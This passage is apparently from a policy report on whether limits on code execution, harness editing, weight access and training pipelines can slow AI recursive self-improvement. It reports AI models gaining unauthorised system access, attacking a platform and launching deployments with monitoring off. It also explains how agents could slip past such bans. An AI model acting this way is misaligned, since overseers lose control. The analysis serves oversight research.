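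*RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) changes even less. Its models are frozen, and it fills a persistent memory by practising in unfamiliar software. One agent sets exercises, a second attempts them, and a third checks the outcome. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer-use tasks, the average score rose from 71.97 to 78.98, and the number of tasks fully completed rose from 31 to 35 out of 82. On Agents' Last Exam, another such set, the average score rose from 83.75 to 84.82, and the number fully completed rose from 33 to 34 out of 67. The agent that set the exercises also saw the target task, so these results do not show how well the memory would help with unrelated work.

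RSIAgent also gives some evidence on starting other agents. On four tasks, broad practice by several agents in parallel averaged 65.52, compared with 56.50 for one long chain of harder exercises and 74.54 for both together. The benefit probably came from the variety of exercises, which a single agent could have worked through one after another. If so, a ban on starting agents would slow this system but not block it.

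Wang and colleagues also tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games with no instructions, and their results are the best measurement of what agents lose when the harness is read-only. The researchers let the agents change nothing, then only their memory, then also their skills, tools and control hooks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3, 59.3 and 77.5 under these conditions, and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2. Changing memory alone therefore produced 47% of the full gain for Opus and 28% for Terra. The agents adapted to one game at a time, so the figures measure how fast an agent improves during a job, not how much of that improvement would carry over to the next one.

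### Frozen weights and a harness that grows

All these systems improved with frozen weights. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, explain why that is possible and ask how far it could go. Suppose that the quality of an agent's work lies between 0 and 1, that it starts at V₀, and that round *t* of revision adds ηₜ. If nothing within the agent's reach can exceed a ceiling B, then

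η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

An endless series of positive gains can have a finite total only if the gains shrink towards zero. The agent can escape diminishing returns only if the set of changes it can make keeps growing.

The argument then depends on two assumptions. The first is that rewriting the harness can enlarge this set without changing the weights. For example, an agent stuck on a test that passes and fails at random might write a small script that isolates the fault, which lets it check repairs it couldn't check before. The second is that the weights impose a limit that no harness can raise. If both hold, improvement with frozen weights must eventually level off, but it may speed up first, and nobody knows how high the limit is.

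An agent's ability to rewrite its harness matters for oversight because developers mostly reassess a model's dangerous capabilities after training-related events, such as a finished training run or a large increase in computing power. They do test models with good harnesses, but a rewrite between assessments may not trigger a new assessment.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues did not test either assumption, but they propose holding the model fixed, giving it more and more tools, and counting how many tasks it can solve at least once in many attempts. If that number never rises, a better harness only gets the agent to the same solutions sooner. Wang and colleagues ran experiments close to this test, with mixed results. On Terminal-Bench, revising the harness solved no more tasks than spending the same number of attempts on the tasks themselves. On one ARC-AGI-3 game, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 11.8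 with a fixed harness, 1.5 when it could change only its memory, and 100 when it could also write tools. These scores follow the pattern that the first assumption predicts, but one game is weak evidence.

Even if the ceiling exists, it applies only until the model is replaced. Zhang and colleagues put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the harness that the Darwin Gödel Machine had evolved with its predecessor, and it scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% in the original harness. An operator who freezes the weights and later upgrades the model keeps the improvements to the harness.

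Adding more agents does less. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that choosing the best of several agents' complete answers can never beat the ceiling of the best single agent, though it reaches that ceiling faster. A majority vote could do better if the agents failed on different tasks, but in their test, 30 agents from one model family tended to fail together, and more than half of them failed on 23 of the 55 tasks. The proof does not cover dividing a large job into parts, which is a common reason for using many agents.

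### A condition for staying able to learn

*Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proves a theorem that at first seems to offer a method for safe self-modification. The theorem uses the *VC dimension*, which measures how flexible a family of models is by the size of the largest set of examples it can sort into two classes in every possible way. A very flexible family can fit any pattern in its training data, including noise, so a good fit is weak evidence of how it will perform on new cases.

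The theorem concerns agents that change themselves whenever a change raises their score. Such an agent keeps a general guarantee that it can learn from enough data if and only if the set of all models it could turn itself into has a VC dimension (a measure of flexibility) below some fixed limit. If that flexibility can grow without limit, no amount of data is enough in the worst case.

To keep an agent on the safe side, Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose two gates. The first accepts a change only if the new version's error on separate validation data is lower by at least 2ε + τ, where τ is a chosen margin and ε allows for chance. The second accepts it only if the new version belongs to a family with a VC dimension of at most K. Up to a constant,

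ε ≈ √((K + log(1/δ)) / n)

where *n* is the number of validation examples and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. With high probability, every change that passes both gates lowers the true error by at least τ.

For an agent with frozen weights, the second gate would be easy to enforce. If everything the agent keeps must fit in a 10-kilobyte file (80,000 bits), and it has no other changing source of information, there are about 2^80,000 possible versions of the agent. A finite family of N models has a VC dimension of at most log₂ N, so the limit on file size keeps K at or below about 80,000.

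With K at 80,000 and 500 validation tasks, however, the first gate would reject every change, because ε would be about 12.6 and an error rate cannot exceed 1. To accept changes that improve the score by 10 percentage points, the operator would need about 32 million validation tasks. These tasks would also have to be independent of the agent's training data. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents read logs from the same benchmark later used to score their offspring.

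Practical systems would have to use a much looser rule, which gives up the guarantee. That may matter little, since large neural networks often learn well even where such bounds guarantee nothing. The bigger problem for anyone who wants to block self-improvement is that the theorem describes when self-modification keeps producing real gains, rather than how to prevent it. An agent that obeyed both gates would improve more reliably. The billing agent's whole loop would also fit in 10 kilobytes.

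### When a person runs the code

Even if a model cannot execute anything, a person can copy its code into a terminal and paste back the result. Whether this defeats the ban on execution depends on how many runs recursive self-improvement needs and how many of those runs a person can start with one action.

Google researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a single job generated and evaluated about 2,500 designs. A person relaying the designs by hand, at five minutes each, would need 208 hours, or about five working weeks. A company might accept even this serious delay for a valuable result.

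The Darwin Gödel Machine would be much harder to run this way, because the agents it tests run commands themselves. Eighty agents attempting 60 tasks each make 4,800 attempts. If each attempt takes 20 commands and each command takes a minute to relay, the relaying alone would take 1,600 hours.

Both estimates assume that a person relays every step. But a model can write the whole loop as one program, including the calls to a model, the tests and the rule for keeping changes, and a person then only has to start it once. If a ban still lets staff run model-written programs unattended, the loop moves into such a program and barely slows. The loop slows a great deal if the ban also covers these programs, including controllers like AlphaEvolve's, because people then have to do the copying.

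The ban is most effective when nobody with access to the model wants to help it improve itself. A model that can only produce text could not improve itself against its operator's wishes unless it persuaded someone to run its code. But the ban has no effect on the billing agent in the earlier example, because its loop never runs code that the model wrote.

### What the narrower limits cost

A ban on code execution also blocks more useful work than any of the other limits. A coding agent that can't run code can't test its own work. RSIAgent controls software by writing small programs, and Recursa takes every step in Python, so neither could do any of its ordinary work under a ban.

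Resetting the agent after each session reduces performance less. In the same experiments, RSIAgent scores 71.97 on OSWorld without its accumulated memory, compared with 78.98 with it. Recursa would lose far more, falling from 55.0% back to 30.0% in the better of its two results. It would lose everything it gained from self-improvement, because for an assistant that has to learn a firm's documents, becoming more useful and improving itself are the same process.

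An operator can avoid most of that loss by freezing the memory instead of erasing it. Zhu, Fan and colleagues let RSIAgent practise, then froze its memory before the final tests, where the agent worked with what it had learned. Freezing ends the loop and keeps past gains, but the agent can no longer adapt when its surroundings change.

A freeze or a reset can easily miss material that carries over between sessions. *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026) lists five kinds that one evolved harness passed on to later sessions: a description of the task, a goal for the session, a map of the approaches tried, helper programs and structured notes.

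A read-only harness interferes least with ordinary use, since most users never need an agent to rewrite its own control code, but it also has the most gaps. One is that an agent can change its code in memory. Gödel Agent, another self-rewriting system, does this while it runs, so locking the stored files does not stop it, although the changes disappear when the program ends. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent as starting with only a command line and writing new tools during the task. An agent that can run code and call a model could also copy its harness to a folder where it has write access, edit the copy and start it as a second agent. Preventing this requires control over the calls to the model, for instance by sending them all through an interface that the agent cannot change.

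Network limits block a narrower route to self-improvement. Wang and colleagues had to disable a component of the system they tested because it fetched outside harnesses that other people had already tuned for the benchmark. An agent without network access has to find such improvements itself, and RSIGym's offline run did not show how much that would slow it.

None of these limits works well on an agent whose job is to write software. Its work has to be saved to be useful, so it can leave scripts and notes in a project that the next session will open. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent edited its own code as it would any other project. The same can happen at a company whose agents maintain the harness they run on. The company can keep the running copy read-only, but the agents' edits take effect as soon as someone installs the next version.

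## Limits on access to model weights

The agents in the previous section improved while their weights stayed frozen. The retraining and successor routes do change weights, so limiting access to the weights may block them, depending on what "access" means. People use the word for four different abilities.

### Four kinds of access

Someone who can read a model's weights can copy them and run the model on other computers, outside its developer's control. An AI agent that can read its own weights could start an unsupervised copy of itself if it also found computers powerful enough to run one.

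Changing the weights directly means writing new numbers into the file. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) mentions methods that try to locate the weights behind a single fact. Ren and colleagues describe earlier work, including networks from the early 1990s that learned to modify their own weights. They argue that having to search through raw weights or low-level code used to hold back self-improving systems, and that today's models avoid much of this search because they can express a change in ordinary language.

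An agent can also start a training run without seeing any weights. It sends examples and settings to a service, which trains the model and makes the new version available. RSIGym's training service works this way and returns only a name for the new version. *RSI-Env* (2026) likewise keeps training outside the environment that the agent can edit.

The last kind of access is to a model's outputs. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on text that another, usually stronger, model produced. This requires only ordinary use of the stronger model.

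| Kind of access | What the agent needs it for |
|---|---|
| Reading or copying weights | Running a copy outside the developer's control; none of the four routes requires it |
| Changing weights directly | Not needed, since training software makes the changes |
| Ordering a training run | The retraining route, and most experiments on the successor route |
| Learning from outputs | Optional on the retraining and successor routes, as a source of training data |

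A read-only weights file does not prevent retraining either, since LoRA, the method RSIGym uses, never alters the original weights.

### A model that orders its own retraining

SEAL, the system that Zweiger and colleagues built at MIT, shows how much a model can change its weights without handling them. The model writes a *self-edit*, which can contain text to train on, settings for the training run, or both. In the main experiment, the model has to learn a short passage well enough to answer questions about it later from memory:

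1. The model reads the passage and writes a list of its implications.
2. A program copies the model and trains the copy on the passage and the list.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. After several attempts, the program picks the list whose copy scored best and trains the original model to write more lists like it.

Step 2 trains the model on the self-edit, which changes its weights. The model's input includes the passage but not the weights, which are far too large to fit. The value of a self-edit still depends on the weights, so one that helped an earlier version of the model may not help the current one. The program therefore scores only self-edits that the current version wrote.

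The table gives the percentage of questions Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly, first when it learned one passage at a time and then when it learned 200 together.

| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and its own list, before SEAL's training | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
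| The passage and its own list, after SEAL's training | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage taught the model almost nothing, while training on its own restatements helped a good deal. Learning to write better lists added another 7.3 points with single passages but only 2.8 points (about 27 of the 974 questions) with 200. The model's lead over the GPT-4.1 result on single passages is too small to mean much. The GPT-4.1 result is a small case of distillation, in which text from a stronger model raised the score by nearly 13 points without OpenAI releasing that model's weights.

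A second experiment used visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark and a much smaller Llama model. Each self-edit specified how to vary the example puzzles and which training settings to use, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. After SEAL's training, 29 of 40 self-edits (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. The test used only eight puzzles, and the researchers had picked ones that the model could solve with the best settings people had found.

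In SEAL, the model gets better at producing the material that improves it, which makes SEAL recursive in the strong sense, though only narrowly. Its material surpassed GPT-4.1's lists after two rounds, but later rounds added little. The model also gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones.

Scoring each self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds because it required training and testing a copy of the model. Two rounds with 50 passages and five attempts per passage would take four to six hours if run one at a time. This is slower than most ways of scoring a model's output, but a small research group could easily do it.

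People still supplied the questions, the training program and the instruction to list implications. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026) let the model, Qwen3-8B, replace that last instruction with its own instructions for what the training text should look like. Qwen3-8B also chose the main training settings. In one version of the experiment, it could consult a record of the best and worst instructions so far.

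With the record, the model's score peaked at 45.1%. This was higher than the result for the instruction to list implications, but lower than the 50.3% for the best human instruction, which was to rewrite the passage in a few different ways. Without the record, the model did about as well as with the instruction to list implications. In both versions the model soon kept proposing similar instructions, and the record sometimes made this worse.

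So a small model could direct its own retraining, but not as well as people who had carefully tuned the instruction. This result is weak evidence about today's strongest agents. Cheong and colleagues switched to Qwen3-8B because earlier Qwen models and models that did not reason before answering often failed to produce usable data and settings, which suggests that success depends heavily on the underlying model.

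A rule against reading the weights would not stop either system. Stopping them would require refusing to run their training jobs or taking away the questions used to score the results.

### Guarding the file

Developers have strong reasons to guard weights anyway. In 2024 the research institute RAND proposed five security levels for them. RAND identified 38 ways to attack and considered attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's report. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines the top level as security that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations.

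The leading developers are well short of that. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report from December that both companies are at or just below level 3. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal groups but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes some of the practical measures. The company gave fewer people and programs standing access to systems that hold weights and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It lists both theft and models hacking their way out of its systems as risks.

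Limits on access to model weights can make copying them much harder while barely affecting training. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it out through a connection limited to one megabyte per second would take more than 11 days, while a five-megabyte file of training examples would pass through in five seconds.

Weight security doesn't stop an AI agent from helping its own developer build a successor. The agent writes training code, submits jobs and reads the results. The computers that run the jobs need to read and change weights, but the agent does not. A successor trained from scratch doesn't use the old weights at all.

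Security work can still slow research by taking up people's time. Anthropic moved researchers from training to safeguards and security, and about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work, so any delay was temporary.

### Learning from the outputs

A competitor that cannot steal a model can still try to distil it. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but most forbid outsiders to do so. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes more than 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to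 that model within 24 hours.

In some of this traffic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, which provided reward signals for training another model. DeepSeek was therefore getting two of the six inputs to self-improvement, an evaluator as well as data to imitate.

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI said in a joint advisory that distillation is the core of the development strategy of DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies recommend looking for suspicious accounts and usage, sharing information between companies, and subtly altering answers to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training.

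Developers have also focused on hiding the model's reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI found models trained on exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security work than models trained on summaries. OpenAI now scans the model's tool calls for leaked reasoning. If a user edits an earlier message, OpenAI also drops the reasoning that followed, so the user can't get the model to reveal it in a new context. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

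Early evidence from actual use, reported in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), suggests that new methods cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent. The measure quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) is the amount of reasoning extracted. The reduction may therefore be smaller for final answers, which a developer cannot hide from paying customers. Distillers can also buy conversations that other people have had with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes this practice as harder to stop than direct attacks.

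These defences slow the transfer of abilities from one developer to another, but they don't hinder a developer that trains its next model on the outputs of its current one, since it can see all of its own model's reasoning. They also make oversight harder. O'Shei objects that customers need the reasoning to notice when an agent is going wrong, and they would particularly want to watch an agent that is changing its own harness on their computer.

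### Published weights

Zweiger and colleagues ran SEAL on Llama and Qwen without needing permission from Meta or Alibaba, which publish the models' weights for anyone to download. A person with the weights has all four kinds of access: they can copy the model, edit it, train it and collect its outputs without going through the developer's systems.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer restrict access for anyone who downloads them. It cannot log or refuse their training jobs, and removing the file from its website does not delete the copies. A licence can forbid some uses, but the developer may never learn that someone has broken it. Computing power, data, the need for a good evaluator and the model's own ability still limit what downloaders can do, though these limits are modest for a small model.

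A developer can keep the weights of its next model private, so that the newest abilities stay behind its own controls. But people who downloaded an earlier model can keep improving it, and other companies can use distillation to copy some of the newer model's abilities into models they publish. Anthropic warns that openly releasing distilled models would spread those abilities beyond any government's control.

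Publishing weights also has benefits, because it lets university researchers test self-improvement methods and report failures, such as the forgetting seen in the SEAL experiments. People disagree about whether to keep publishing them. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes two open letters from the summer of 2026, one stressing the importance of open-weight models and the other calling for control over the pace of AI development.

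### How much weight security slows self-improvement

Weight security arguably does little to prevent recursive self-improvement. The developers with the strongest models also have the most computing power and staff, and they permit their agents to do research. Preventing theft of the weights does not affect that work, and the harness and advice routes need only the model's outputs. Ideas can also leak when the weights are secure. RAND identified 44 ways to attack the algorithmic insights behind a model and found that these insights are harder to protect than the weights because they are not kept in one place.

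According to the blog AI Lab Watch, an earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy called for security against theft by states once a model could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Better security would be a sensible response, but on its own it would not stop the acceleration.

The argument for using weight security to limit recursive self-improvement is that it keeps the process where someone can watch and stop it. A developer can revoke an agent's permissions, cap its budget or cancel its training jobs, but only while the agent runs on systems the developer controls. Someone who steals the weights can remove these limits and start their own self-improvement loop. A model that copies its own weights to outside computers can do the same if it finds enough computing power.

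Harjas (2026) argues in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that a developer that is well ahead can slow down for safety. If a rival state stole an AI system able to do research better than people, the developer would lose that lead and much of its room for caution. The argument assumes that the developer would use its lead to slow down, and that the rival state would have the computing power to make use of the system.

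The risk of a model getting out has also become less hypothetical. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's incidents happened because someone had left internet access open by mistake, not because of a break-in to its own systems or a theft of weights. Still, an agent that can get into other organisations' computers has one of the skills it would need to run a copy of itself there.

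Both arguments are right, but about different self-improvement loops. Weight security can block a loop that depends on stolen or escaped weights if it is strong enough to stop the attacker. Level 3 security is not strong enough to stop a capable state. Weight security also preserves the ability to stop the developer's own loop, but it doesn't require anyone to do so. Slowing that loop takes a separate decision about which training jobs agents may start.

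## Limits on access to the training pipeline

A developer that has secured its model's weights must still decide how much of the training process agents may control. It can let them make every choice that goes into a new model, or reserve some of those choices for people.

### Where agents can influence training

Agents can choose or write training data, set rewards, change the training code and settings, launch runs, score the results, and decide which results to keep. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that much of this is already done by agents at leading developers. They generate and filter data, supply reward signals, write most of the research code, and help build and interpret the tests of new models. People still set the broad direction and make the major decisions, such as whether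 to deploy a model.

| Reserved for people | What the developer loses | What happens to the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing or writing data | Volume, and examples aimed at the current model's weaknesses | It waits, or agents work on the code instead |
| Setting rewards | Little if people write a rule that a program applies; a great deal if they score every attempt | It waits |
| Changing code and settings | Speed in trying out ideas | It waits while people carry out the agents' suggestions |
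| Launching runs | Minutes per launch, and work overnight | It waits for a person, who may start hundreds of runs at once |
| Scoring results | Fast, cheap comparison of candidates | It slows to the pace of human judgement |
| Deciding what to keep | Speed in passing on gains | It waits for each decision, and stops if people refuse |

The human time required depends mostly on how often a person has to act. In RSIGym's offline run, the agent collected about 2,600 training examples. A person who spent ten minutes on each would need 433 hours, or about eleven working weeks. The time needed for rewards varies much more. Writing a test for a program to apply is done once, while scoring a million attempts by hand at a minute each would take about eight years of full-time work.

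A rule requiring approval to launch training runs has a similar weakness to the ban on code execution, because one approval can cover a single run or a program that starts hundreds. The rule limits training only if it specifies how much computing power each approval covers.

A rule on deployment has to cover use inside the company, because a new model can start contributing to its successor as soon as staff and agents use it for research, before any public release. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that governance requirements tied to public release therefore miss the risks of automated research.

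### The evaluator and the decision to keep a change

AI4AI-Bench showed that an agent barred from writing data can still improve training code. If an agent is barred from the code instead, it can still prepare data, although data preparation alone achieved almost nothing in RSIGym. But every form of the retraining and successor routes needs an evaluator and a decision about which version to keep.

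Suppose an agent proposes 100 changes, of which 40 would raise a model's score by one point and 60 would lower it by one. Keeping them all loses 20 points. A perfect evaluator keeps only the good ones and gains 40. An evaluator that is right 80% of the time keeps 32 good changes and 12 bad ones, for a gain of 20. At 60% accuracy it keeps 24 of each, for no net gain. Since the proposals are the same each time, whether the system improves depends only on the evaluator's accuracy.

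Agents can replace the evaluator to some extent by writing their own tests or asking another model to judge, though self-judgement failed in the earlier harness experiments. The decision to keep a change is harder to replace. An agent may know that its new training method works, but the method does not enter the next model until the developer accepts it. The people who make this decision can therefore block the retraining and successor routes inside their company by refusing changes, as long as agents cannot bypass their permissions. If people keep approving changes, they only slow the loop.

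### The "Bare Minimum Mitigations" proposals

In 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for a rule that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. They did not say what would count as meaningful approval. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, April 2025) proposes an answer based on a two-day workshop of 20 experts.

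The threat model covers two risks. The first is that agents doing a developer's research could pursue goals the developer did not intend. Such agents could plant harmful content in synthetic training data, falsify safety experiments, or fail to report another model's bad behaviour when grading it. They could also use computing power meant for experiments to run an unauthorised deployment of their own. The second is that capabilities could improve very fast, in which case governments and safety teams may not adapt in time, and a stolen or escaped model could go on improving elsewhere.

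Clymer and colleagues made four recommendations, tied to two thresholds. By the time agents automate most internal research and engineering, developers should:

1. understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained, tested and judged safe;
2. be able to detect agents seriously misusing computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs.

By the time agents can rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities with little computing power and little human help, developers should also:

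3. quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research;
4. have security strong enough to stop both well-resourced attackers and their own AI systems from taking critical software.

A developer crosses the first threshold when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. If output is proportional to staff, that happens once agents more than double what each person produces. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, but even half the estimate would put it at the threshold. The first two recommendations are therefore probably due already, at least at Anthropic.

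Developers do not appear to ensure that the people responsible for frontier AI development understand the work. Bodkin and colleagues found no published assurance regime that requires evidence of this understanding for development to continue. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Clymer and colleagues advised developers not to rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. Agents now summarise and analyse the results of safety evaluations, but according to Pistillo and colleagues, no developer can guarantee that its agents are aligned.

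Companies have made more progress on the second recommendation. Anthropic and OpenAI both run automated monitors over most of their agents' internal activity. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI's agents have also launched deployments with monitoring switched off, which is close to the unauthorised deployment that workshop participants had in mind.

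Pistillo and colleagues report that companies' disclosure of automated research is voluntary, sporadic and based on their own measures. The most extensive outside assessment so far had most of its decisive evidence redacted. The fourth recommendation also remains unmet, because the leading developers' security does not reliably keep out state hackers. It is less clear whether the last two recommendations are overdue, because nobody has shown that the second threshold has been crossed.

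### Whether safety survives repeated changes

An approval covers a system as it was when someone checked it. If the system or its environment later changes, the approval can become worthless. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how this happens with small programs that perform protected actions, such as reading a private record or using a tool on someone's behalf.

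Each history starts with a correct program that checks for permission before every action. A language model with fixed weights then rewrites the program over several rounds to make it more efficient. The new version can store an earlier permission and check again only when the user's access token changes. A program that does this passes all the original tests. The researchers then add a rule that makes permission also depend on another grant further up the chain. If someone revokes that grant without changing the token, the rewritten program keeps acting without permission.

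After four rounds of rewriting, 22 of the 24 programs optimised by GPT-5.6 Sol became unsafe when the rule changed. Programs optimised by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended instead to fail to do work that was allowed, while those optimised by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. The original programs all still worked under the new rule, so the rewriting had introduced the weakness, and no test could have revealed it before the rule changed.

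The outcome depended on how the system chose which program to run. In 48 further histories, the researchers built the loop from parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar archive-based system. When the loop ranked versions by their old scores, it was still running an unsafe program after 100 rounds in 22 of the 48 histories, even though each of those 22 archives contained a correct alternative. Choosing by current tests produced a correct program in all 48, but 6 of these programs acted without permission when the researchers tried new combinations of events.

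A separate comparison shows why the decision to keep a change matters so much. When the researchers rechecked only the version that the model would edit next, 22 of 72 histories ended with an unsafe program in use. When they rechecked the version in use instead, none did on the main tests, even when the model was editing an unsafe version.

Rejecting bad proposals was not enough either. The researchers took 42 programs that had already failed and asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet to repair each one. In 14 cases, both of a model's proposed repairs failed. Under the common rule of keeping the current version when nothing better passes, the faulty program stayed in use all 14 times. Restoring the original made all 14 safe. A reviewer who can only reject new changes has the same problem, and also needs the power to roll back or switch off what is already running.

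The starting point for repairs also mattered. In another test on the same 42 failures, with weaker models doing the editing, 14 programs were still unsafe after six rounds when the models revised the current version, compared with only one when they worked from the original program.

Programs still improved under these safeguards. In 288 matched comparisons over 12 rounds, full testing from the start kept every program correct while cutting running costs by more than 43% on average, not counting the cost of the tests. Returning to an earlier version that passed current checks did equally well. The experiment is limited evidence about strong recursion, because the models doing the rewriting never changed. The result also depends on the tests being correct, and correct tests are much easier to write for access permissions than for the goals of a new model.

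Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, tried to measure something broader, namely whether a system drifts from its intended behaviour as it improves. They ran Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness for up to 20 cycles each. At every cycle a *goal drift index* compared the new answer with the first one:

drift = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

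Each term measures how far the answers have moved in that respect. The process was designed to stop if drift passed 0.44, an answer broke every constraint, or quality stopped improving. Average quality rose from 0.672 to 0.795 in coding and from 0.689 to 0.805 in mathematics, with no broken constraints. In truthfulness it rose only from 0.678 to 0.704, with 170 violations, more than half of them fabrications.

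The results provide little evidence about self-modification, because only feedback in a prompt carries over between cycles. The system refines an answer while the model stays the same. Sahoo and colleagues also ran no comparison without the safeguards, so the safeguards may not have caused the low drift. The index counts any departure from the first answer, including a correction. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of tasks that converged, 27.5% and 91.5%.

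Such work responds to the worry that small losses add up. In an example from *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), each generation keeps 99% of the previous one's compliance with safety rules, so only about 60% (0.99⁵⁰) remains after 50 generations. A loss too small for any single check to detect could therefore become serious. The 99% rate is assumed rather than measured, and real losses may not be steady.

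There is some evidence that AI systems lose safeguards as they change themselves. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, reports that models trained on their own outputs refuse unsafe requests less often, and that stored experience can override an agent's original limits. But *SEABench* (2026) objects that the main earlier study compared agents before and after they changed themselves without establishing that the changes caused the failures. Anyone approving changes can, with little effort, guard against slow decline by comparing each version with a fixed early one as well as with its immediate predecessor.

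### Human approval as a rate limit

If every change needs a person's approval, the self-improvement loop can go no faster than people can review changes. Suppose a company has ten reviewers who each spend five hours a day reviewing, and a proper review takes an hour. Together they can properly review 50 changes a day. If agents propose more than that, the company can let a queue build up or give each change less time.

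| Changes proposed per day (N) | Approved per day with a full hour each | Queue after 20 working days | Time per change if all go through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 60 minutes |
| 100 | 50 | 1,000 | 30 minutes |
| 400 | 50 | 7,000 | 7.5 minutes |
| 2,000 | 50 | 39,000 | 1.5 minutes |

If the company insists on full reviews, the number of approved changes stays at 50 a day however productive the agents become. Progress can still speed up somewhat, because agents can choose their best proposals to submit. Suppose the effects of proposals follow a bell curve centred on zero and agents can rank them perfectly. A twentyfold increase in proposals, from 100 to 2,000 a day, would then make progress about 2.9 times faster on average, because reviewers would see the best 2.5% instead of the best half. Agents could also pack several changes into one proposal, but an hour would then no longer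 be enough to review it.

If the company lets everything through, there is no rate limit, and by the last row of the table there is hardly any review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal whenever submissions consistently exceed what reviewers can handle, and that the remedy is to limit how much is submitted. In the example, the company would tell agents to stop at 50 proposals a day.

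Open-source AI projects seem to be reviewing code less thoroughly. Bodkin and colleagues studied code changes at 224 organisations and found that the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. For changes with no detected AI use, the share that another person formally reviewed held at around 80%. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early 2024 rate, and to 36% for changes with signs of AI use. Cleaner code might partly explain the drop, but it is also what one would expect if people kept approving changes while checking them less closely.

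The pressure to loosen review grows as everything else gets faster. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the slowest step limits the speed of the whole. Anthropic says human review is already the bottleneck for its code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Removing the wait would make those sessions five times faster. Requiring human approval can therefore slow a developer a great deal, which also gives the developer a strong reason to drop the requirement.

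### Concentrating review on the changes that matter most

Critics argue that human approval will become a formality. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that a reviewer needs usable evidence, time, authority and a way to change the outcome, and many reviewers will lack at least one of these. More time alone may not solve the problem. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people working with an AI agent chose, 86% of the time, the option it had secret instructions to favour. Some might have preferred that option anyway, but the result suggests that whoever frames a decision can largely determine its outcome.

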